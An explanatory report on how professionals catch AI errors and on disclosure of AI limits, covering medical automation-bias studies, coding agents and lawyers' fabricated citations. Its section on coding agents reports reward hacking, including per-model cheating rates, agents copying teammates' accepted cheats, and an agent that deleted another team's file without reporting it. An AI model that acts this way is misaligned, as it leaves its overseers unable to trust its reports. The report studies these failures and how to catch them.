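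The main objection is that the bill would shift risk from developers to professionals. A doctor's formal duties would stay the same, because she must already check the advice she gives, but she would lose a co-defendant. Suppose a patient suffers $1 million in harm, and a jury would have found the developer 60% at fault and the doctor 40%. If the developer is immune, either the doctor pays the whole sum or the patient goes without $600,000, depending on the state's rules for dividing damages. The bill has no matching protection for a doctor who read the documents carefully but was misled by an error the documents didn't mention.

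The immunity could also weaken developers' incentive to fix errors, because disclosing a failure reduces their legal risk and may be cheaper than fixing it. Professionals who choose their own tools could still punish a developer by switching to another one, but a doctor whose hospital chose the tool couldn't.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the day Lummis introduced it, and as of December 2026 there is no sign that it has moved since. Its start date, 1 December 2025, has gone by, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Law360's *Senate Permitting Bill May Sink Beneath Blue Wave* reports that Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, so a new version would need support from a different majority.

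### The end of the health-record labels

The US government has also required disclosure of AI tools' limits through the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and the products it certifies support more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

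Since January 2025, a rule that ONC issued in December 2023 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give its users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. The rule therefore requires disclosure of interests as well as limits.

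ONC is now withdrawing this requirement. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. But ONC kept its plan to drop the 31 items, and the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

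According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage.

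Most commenters on the proposal opposed dropping the information. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read it at the bedside but argues that they were never its main audience. The hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety could ask for the information before a tool went live and later compare the maker's promises with the results. They can still demand it in purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but will have to negotiate for it.

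Nonalgorithmic also argues that, for the many tools outside FDA review, the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum. This goes slightly too far, because the maker of such a tool must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, although the FDA doesn't check this before the tool goes on sale.

### Can a busy professional use these documents?

Little research has measured how often clinicians open an AI tool's documentation. ONC's claim that they rarely do is plausible, but it doesn't show that they have no use for the information.

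In one experiment, twelve clinicians worked through cases in a simulated patient record that showed each patient's risk of getting worse as a score. They didn't mention the score when they first analysed a case. After the researchers asked about it, they discussed it in later cases, but they weren't sure how to interpret it and wanted to see the evidence behind it. They seem to have needed information about the score, even though they hadn't looked for it.

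Before ONC's rule took effect, researchers compared the documentation for 12 models from the records company Epic with published guidelines on what developers should report. The median model's documentation contained 39% of the recommended items. The documents usually described the model's purpose but often left out tests at other hospitals and results by race or sex. A doctor who read them would often not have learned whether the model worked for patients like hers, so low readership may partly reflect poor documents.

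Time is the other obstacle. Suppose a doctor's record system contains ten predictive tools, each with 31 items to read, and she spends 20 seconds on each item. She would need about an hour and three-quarters to read everything, and would have to reread it as the makers updated their tools. If all 500 doctors at her hospital did this, they would spend about 860 hours. A committee of five could read the same documents in under nine hours of combined time and tell the doctors the few facts that affect care.

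The doctor needs something much shorter, at the moment she makes a decision. A warning like "This score is unreliable in patients on dialysis" is useful if it appears when she opens such a patient's record, but she could easily forget it if she had only read it in a manual months earlier. The FDA's recommendation to flag missing or unexpected data works this way. So do designs that let a clinician check a sentence in an AI summary by clicking on it to see the part of the record it came from.

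But someone still has to write the full document, because a hospital can't pick out the one fact that matters without it. A large hospital can insist on getting the document when it buys the software, but a two-doctor practice has little power to negotiate for it and no committee to read it, so the small practice will probably lose the most when the federal requirement ends.

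## Do doctors catch AI errors better than laypeople?

Doctors usually catch AI errors better than laypeople, but not reliably. In most experiments, doctors give more correct answers than students or laypeople when an AI's advice is wrong. But wrong advice makes most doctors less accurate too, and in at least one study the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell as much as beginners'. Doctors also reject good advice, which does more harm as AI systems improve.

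The case for telling experts less about an AI's limits assumes that they will notice its mistakes. Biro and colleagues found that most doctors miss errors in AI-drafted messages, which counts against this assumption, but their experiment included no laypeople. Other researchers have compared doctors with laypeople, and with doctors working unaided, mostly on diagnoses.

### How researchers measure automation bias

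Researchers usually show people a set of cases along with an AI's suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. They then compare each person's answers with the ones she gave unaided, or with the answers of a similar group that got different advice. This tells them how often people are right when the AI is right, and how often they are right when it is wrong. Together with the AI's own accuracy, those two figures determine how well the person and the AI do as a pair:

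Joint accuracy = (AI's accuracy × human accuracy when the AI is right) + (AI's error rate × human accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, published the figures needed for an example. They asked 259 Swedish doctors and medical students to diagnose ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants went through the photographs unaided, then again in a new order with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made the suggestions up, so that 18 were right and three were wrong. The "AI" was therefore 85.7% accurate. Participants were right 83% of the time when its suggestion was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong:

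(0.857 × 0.83) + (0.143 × 0.25) = 0.711 + 0.036 = 0.747

This matches the 75% joint accuracy that Hedman and colleagues report. Unaided, the participants had scored 64%, so the advice helped on average. (The paper's count of individual decisions implies 78% instead of 83%, which would lower the total to about 70%.)

On the three photographs with wrong AI suggestions, participants' accuracy fell from 41% unaided to 25% with the AI, a drop the average doesn't show. Of their 322 correct unaided answers, they changed 174 to wrong ones.

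The formula also gives the accuracy an AI needs in order to help. In this experiment, right suggestions raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong ones lowered it by 16, so an AI that was right more than half the time would have helped on balance. With the lower count, the threshold would be about 60%. Most current medical AI would easily exceed both thresholds. A tool can therefore raise a hospital's average accuracy while making its doctors less accurate on the cases the tool gets wrong.

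Deciding which wrong answers count as automation bias is harder. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee radiologists, counted any response that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That rule is clear, but it also includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI, since a confusing case can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way.

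*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a good way to separate errors caused by AI from errors doctors would have made anyway. The AI ran in the background of every consultation, but only some of the doctors could see its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations, compared with 40.4% for doctors who couldn't see it. Most of the matching errors would probably have happened without the AI, and the 16.5-point difference could be due to chance.

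### Does AI training protect doctors?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

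Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a physician was in, graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The gap was wider for the physicians' top diagnosis, which was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

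These averages understate the effect because they cover all six cases, and only three came with wrong advice. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, it would have scored about 62% on the other three, a loss of 23 points. The averages may also include many physicians who never read the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

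Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't tell us whether it helped. But the results show that AI errors can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. A senior colleague's mistaken hunch can mislead a doctor too. Both groups in the trial saw AI advice, so the results can't show whether doctors were misled because the advice came from AI or because it was wrong. A control group given the same wrong diagnoses, in the same words, by a human specialist could separate the two explanations. If that group did just as badly, the AI would be no more misleading than a specialist giving the same wrong advice.

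*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate, whether they believed it came from a human or an AI.

Even if the reply is right, wrong AI advice is still a serious problem, because one model can give the same wrong advice in a thousand hospitals on the same day, while a colleague's hunch affects one patient. But the reply does matter for disclosure. If doctors follow wrong advice from humans and AIs equally, simply telling a doctor that advice came from an AI is unlikely to protect her.

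Whether flawed AI is worse than none is a separate question, which would need a control group with no advice. An earlier trial by the same researchers, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough idea. Physicians with the same kind of training scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. The 73.3% that physicians scored with flawed advice is well above 42.6%. The two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases, so this is only a hint that physicians may do better with an AI that is often wrong than with none.

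### Does experience protect doctors?

The classic study is the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results:

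| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they still misread most of those mammograms. Both columns cover only scans shown with a suggestion, so part of the difference between them may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones hurting.

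Some newer studies are more encouraging about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, and the AI sometimes flagged one that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the false alarm. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 46.7%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. These percentages are based on only 30 readings per group. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

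Hedman and colleagues' ear study gives a less comforting picture. The table shows how accuracy changed when participants saw the suggestions.

| Clinical experience | 18 photographs with right suggestions | Three photographs with wrong suggestions | Loss from wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% | 18 points |
| Up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% | 16 points |
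| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% | 15 points |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% | 20 points |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced doctors were right about twice as often as the students. But wrong suggestions lowered the experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points, more than any other group's, because they got more answers right unaided. As a share of their unaided accuracy, they lost a little over a third, while the students lost about half.

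Hedman and colleagues conclude that the most experienced doctors were not misled by the wrong suggestions. That is hard to reconcile with a fall from 56% to 36%, though with 34 doctors and three photographs the fall is only about 20 answers. The three photographs were also harder than the rest, so people may have been more willing to give up their own view.

A patient choosing between a specialist's advice and a student's should look at absolute accuracy and choose the specialist. For disclosure, the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading tool matters more, because a good warning might prevent it. An expert whose accuracy falls from 56% alone to 36% with a misleading tool has at least as much to gain from knowing where the tool fails as a student who falls from 35% to 17%.

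In the wider literature, experience seems to help, but not consistently. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that distinguished correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, and experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, reports that researchers still disagree about whether inexperience, mental workload and trust consistently cause automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of this bias also varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

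People also seem bad at noticing when an AI has misled them. In the ear study, participants' confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6 on the photographs with wrong suggestions, even though their accuracy fell by 16 points. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups said the chatbot had influenced them more than students whose accuracy didn't change said it had, so they knew it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was good. This makes it risky to ask doctors whether they need more information about a tool, since those it has misled may not realize that they do.

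### Doctors and laypeople compared

The largest comparison of doctors and laypeople appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. An earlier version is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), in which Xu, Hu and colleagues recruited 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin conditions with and without an AI's help.

Laypeople judged whether spots in photographs were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless moles. The AI was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. With its help, their overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 9 to 13 points, depending on how its answer was explained. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 15 to 21 points. Overall accuracy improved only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. One of the researchers, Marzyeh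 Ghassemi, made the same point to Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

By contrast, physicians' performance barely declined when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute this to physicians' training, which lets them check an explanation against what they already know. A layperson may lack that knowledge and so treat the explanation as evidence.

The difference in results is much less clear than it looks, because the two groups did different tasks. Physicians had to name the disease in their own words, from photographs that included several conditions doctors often misdiagnose. Unaided, they got their first choice right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy by 20 points, however much they trusted it. Xu and colleagues themselves say that the two studies are not directly comparable.

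To make a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Participants counted as "deferential" if they were right on at least some photographs where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. More students than physicians were deferential, by about 7 points after statistical controls. But a student who ignored the AI and misjudged both hard photographs on her own would also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects lack of skill. The difference still suggests that physicians would catch more errors than students, which fits the results by experience.

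Studies may also underestimate how well laypeople catch AI errors, because participants often have little motivation to look for them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. A woman worried about a mole on her own arm has more reason to check an AI's answer than a paid participant looking at photographs of strangers, though she may also be more easily frightened.

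Nobody seems to have tested specialists, generalists, students and laypeople on the same task with the same AI errors. The ideal experiment would record everyone's unaided answers first and use cases that laypeople can sometimes get right, because otherwise the AI errors could not lower their scores.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians a task that members of the public had already done. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as much less sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered, so they could have worked out that the labels meant nothing.

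Most of the physicians didn't catch the error. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others, then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, but the physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. The public had made the same mistakes in the earlier version of the task, which did not link the labels to AI.

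Vinas and colleagues admit that deferring to a classification can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about a disease, and that they never told participants whether anyone had tested the AI. But inventing the disease also made the experiment useful, because it showed that physicians' general training in weighing evidence didn't make up for having no medical knowledge to rely on. Doctors therefore seem to catch AI errors that conflict with what they know about medicine, but they are about as likely as the public to miss errors about things medicine doesn't teach, such as whether a tool sorts patients into meaningful groups.

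### When doctors reject good advice

Appropriate reliance also requires doctors to accept an AI's advice when it is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that they might not. In late 2023, 50 American physicians each received up to six difficult cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4, 74% for those with only conventional resources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

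The scores alone aren't enough to conclude that the physicians ignored good advice. The researchers had developed their own prompt for GPT-4 over several attempts, while most of the physicians had little practice with chatbots, so some may never have got the answer the researchers did.

Newer trials found larger gains from AI. In the earlier trial by Qazi's group, physicians with a language model outscored those without one by 27.5 points after adjustment, although the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that analysed the case separately, compared its conclusions with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using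 conventional resources. Neither AI-assisted score differed significantly from the AI's own.

Everett and colleagues credit the design for the improvement, because the cases were the same as in Goh and colleagues' trial and the AI alone scored about as well in both. That seems plausible, though the clinicians of 2025 may also have been more used to chatbots. The design also had a weakness. When the clinician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as confirmation may be seeing her own opinion repeated. Among clinicians who used the AI as a second opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

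In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those of an AI that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the original answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

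So the physicians were about equally good at taking good advice and resisting bad advice. But good advice was much more common, so they missed 61 chances to correct themselves and gave up a correct answer because of bad advice only 17 times. These counts imply that the AI was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying it, though they would then have been wrong in the 31 cases where they were right to resist it.

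The physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought the AI's citations didn't support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did. Checking the sources therefore seems to protect against AI errors only if the doctor reads them critically, although doctors who already found an answer convincing may also have judged its citations more generously.

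As AI becomes more accurate, rejecting its correct suggestions accounts for more of its users' errors. If the participants in the ear study had used an AI that was right 95% of the time, and had responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, their joint accuracy would be 80%. About four-fifths of their remaining errors would come from rejecting correct suggestions. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" could lead users to reject more correct suggestions.

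Experts may be more prone than non-experts to reject correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the esophagus that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after a correct AI suggestion. Experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

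Professions may differ too. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI and mostly trusted their own judgment. A single notice for "health professionals" would suit neither group very well, because the nurses needed help resisting bad advice and the dermatologists may have needed help accepting good advice.

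### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

All of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show how months of using an AI affect a doctor. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out polyps, looking only at procedures the doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

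A fall of 6 points in three months is large, but the researchers did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain part of it. Doctors may also have been less attentive without the AI rather than less able, in which case their performance might recover if they went back to working alone.

If the effect is real, it weakens the argument that experts need to know less about an AI's limits because they can judge its output. Doctors' accuracy when the AI is wrong would fall over time without anyone noticing, because joint accuracy could stay high as long as the AI was usually right. A hospital could check for this by having its doctors assess some cases unaided every few months and comparing their scores with earlier ones. That wouldn't work for doctors who have always trained with AI, because they would have no earlier unaided scores.

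## Do programmers and lawyers catch AI errors in their own fields?

AI errors are easier to find in code and legal citations than in a diagnosis. A programmer can run the code to see if it fails, and a lawyer can look up a case to see if it exists, while a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether she was right. So if any experts can manage with less information about an AI's limits, programmers and lawyers probably can. But lawyers don't always check, and US judges have dealt with hundreds who relied on cases or quotations that an AI seems to have invented. Programmers have a different problem, because the best AI agents now often write better code than they do and sometimes cheat on the tests meant to check it.

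### What running the code can reveal

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a login page. When she tests it, the page accepts a correct password and rejects a wrong one. It could still let in anyone who types a particular string of characters into the password box, a common kind of security hole. A test would find the hole in under a second, but only if she thought to write it.

A programmer who has dealt with such a break-in will think of the test sooner than a beginner. But she still has to remember the missing test herself, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Doctors had the same kind of difficulty with AI drafts that left out the signs of a blood clot.

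### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known trial of experienced programmers measured speed, not errors, but it is relevant because the programmers badly misjudged their own performance. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools (METR, 2026).

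The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. On a task that would take an hour without AI, the typical developer spent about 71 minutes with it and thought she had spent about 48.

These programmers had years of experience with the code, yet they misjudged something as simple as how long their own work took. Wrong suggestions also made the Swedish doctors less accurate at diagnosing ear infections, but no less confident. Professionals' own impressions are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much they need to know about a tool. They need measurements, and usually only the tool's maker or an outside tester has those.

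The 19% figure is out of date, and METR has struggled to replace it. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. METR thinks this probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

For example, AI might let four of ten developers work twice as fast and not help the other six. If the four refuse to join the experiment, it will show no benefit, even though AI would cut the group's average time by 20%.

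Developers' refusals to work without AI also make it harder to find out what programmers can do unaided. A software firm whose developers refuse can't regularly test their unaided skills, as a hospital could with its staff.

### When the AI is the better programmer

In most of the medical experiments, the researchers assumed that a competent doctor could recognise the AI's mistake. The equivalent assumption about programmers is getting weaker. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

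METR can tell which half succeeded because it chose tasks whose answers it can check. A programmer who gives an agent a 27-hour job often has no known answer to check the result against. If she spends an hour reading the result, that is less than 4% of the time she would have needed to write it herself.

Models do worse on tasks that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

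This suggests that the programmer's advantage now comes more from knowing what the program is for than from spotting a faulty line. An agent may write a bug-free function that applies a discount to every order when the company meant it only for first-time customers. A programmer who knows the company's intent can catch that mistake even if the agent is better at programming. It is unclear how long this advantage will last, since the models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

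### How often agents cheat

A programmer who relies on tests also has to worry about agents that cheat to pass them. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent cheats to satisfy an automated check. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

The table combines results from Gray Swan's page with further results from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The last column shows how many of 200 tasks would involve cheating if agents behaved at work as they did in the test.

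| Model | Runs with cheating | Out of 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | about 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | about 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | about 28 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | about 102 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | about 126 |

The real numbers are probably lower, because a safety test is likely to offer more tempting shortcuts than ordinary work. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the same as Fable 5.2. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

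Even so, imprecision can't explain such large differences between models. A programmer can't guess them from the maker's name, since two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight. She can't rely on last year's experience either, because Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. Disclosures about a model's limits should include this sort of fact, but the EU's AI Act won't require it for ordinary coding assistants.

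One of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, shows how a reviewer could miss an agent's error. The agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of partly finished software that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Checking the free space would not have revealed the problem, because the agent had in fact freed up space.

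### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

Agents may cheat far more often in a team than alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

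When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a fresh problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Vaid's 33% and Gray Swan's 0.8% are compatible because the models and tasks differed, and Vaid told the agents that passing the visible tests was enough. A provider could truthfully publish a cheating rate of 1% that is almost useless to a firm running fifty agents in one shared workspace. A useful disclosure would have to state whether the agents worked alone, what they knew about the tests and what they could see of each other's work.

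A programmer who rejects a bad change should also remove it from any record that other agents read, or start the next task with a clean record.

She can also protect herself by keeping some tests where the agent can't see or change them. Suppose an agent has to write a function that calculates sales tax, and it can read 20 tests. It could pass them all by storing the 20 expected answers and returning them. Five more tests that it has never seen would expose the trick.

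Someone who knows the right tax on five purchases, such as an accountant, can write those five tests without being a better programmer than the agent. So experts can still check a stronger model when they have an independent source of right answers. But they also have to know that agents sometimes cheat, or they have no reason to hide the tests. An identity notice wouldn't include that warning.

Hidden tests wouldn't have saved the other team's file. To save it, she would need a list of everything the agent changed or deleted, which the provider can build into the product. She would also need to know her colleagues' work well enough to see which item mattered, and the provider can't supply that knowledge.

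### Which legal errors are cheap to find

An invented case is about the easiest AI error for any professional to catch. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides citation errors into five kinds:

- The cited case doesn't exist.
- The citation leads to a real case, but a different one from the case named.
- The case is right, but the cited page doesn't support the point.
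- The quotation doesn't appear in the case.
- The case is real and correctly cited, but it doesn't stand for what the lawyer uses it to prove.

By searching a case database, a layperson can find the first two as well as a lawyer can. Finding the others requires opening the decision, and the last also requires understanding it, which is where a lawyer's training is most valuable. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for such checks from the non-profit Free Law Project.

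### How many lawyers submit invented material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. As he defines it in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database excludes fake citations that no court addressed. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

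Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download date.

Lawyers do much better than these shares suggest, because they file most cases. According to *Pro Se Automation*, a study of American court records, people without a lawyer filed 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. If the database entries came from the same mix of cases, a case filed by a self-represented person would be about seven times as likely to appear there as one filed by a lawyer. The true ratio could be lower, because the database also includes state courts, where more people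 probably go without a lawyer.

Legal training may explain some of that gap, and so may better software or colleagues who check the work. Lawyers probably don't simply avoid AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, had used it on the job.

### Lawyers who knew they were using AI

Telling these lawyers that they were dealing with an AI would usually have added nothing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case, a federal judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT made up. In a Colorado case that Vaquill summarises, a lawyer discovered the problem before the hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, and served 90 days of it.

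AI products designed for lawyers still carry a risk of error. In *Farris*, a federal appeals case from April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that search real sources before answering. Today's tools are better, but lawyers who assume a specialist product has solved the problem would benefit from seeing its current error rate.

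*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes what may be the clearest example, a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. His colleagues worked under rules on AI use, and over 200 of them had gone through training, but he still filed a brief with quotations that didn't appear in the cases he cited. When he learned of this, he filed a new version without the quotation marks, but it still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm.

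He had plenty of expertise in law and at least some in AI, but even after the warning he didn't open the decisions and compare them with his argument. In an Oregon case, too, a court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported did not count as a correction. The costs and penalties in that case came to more than $110,000.

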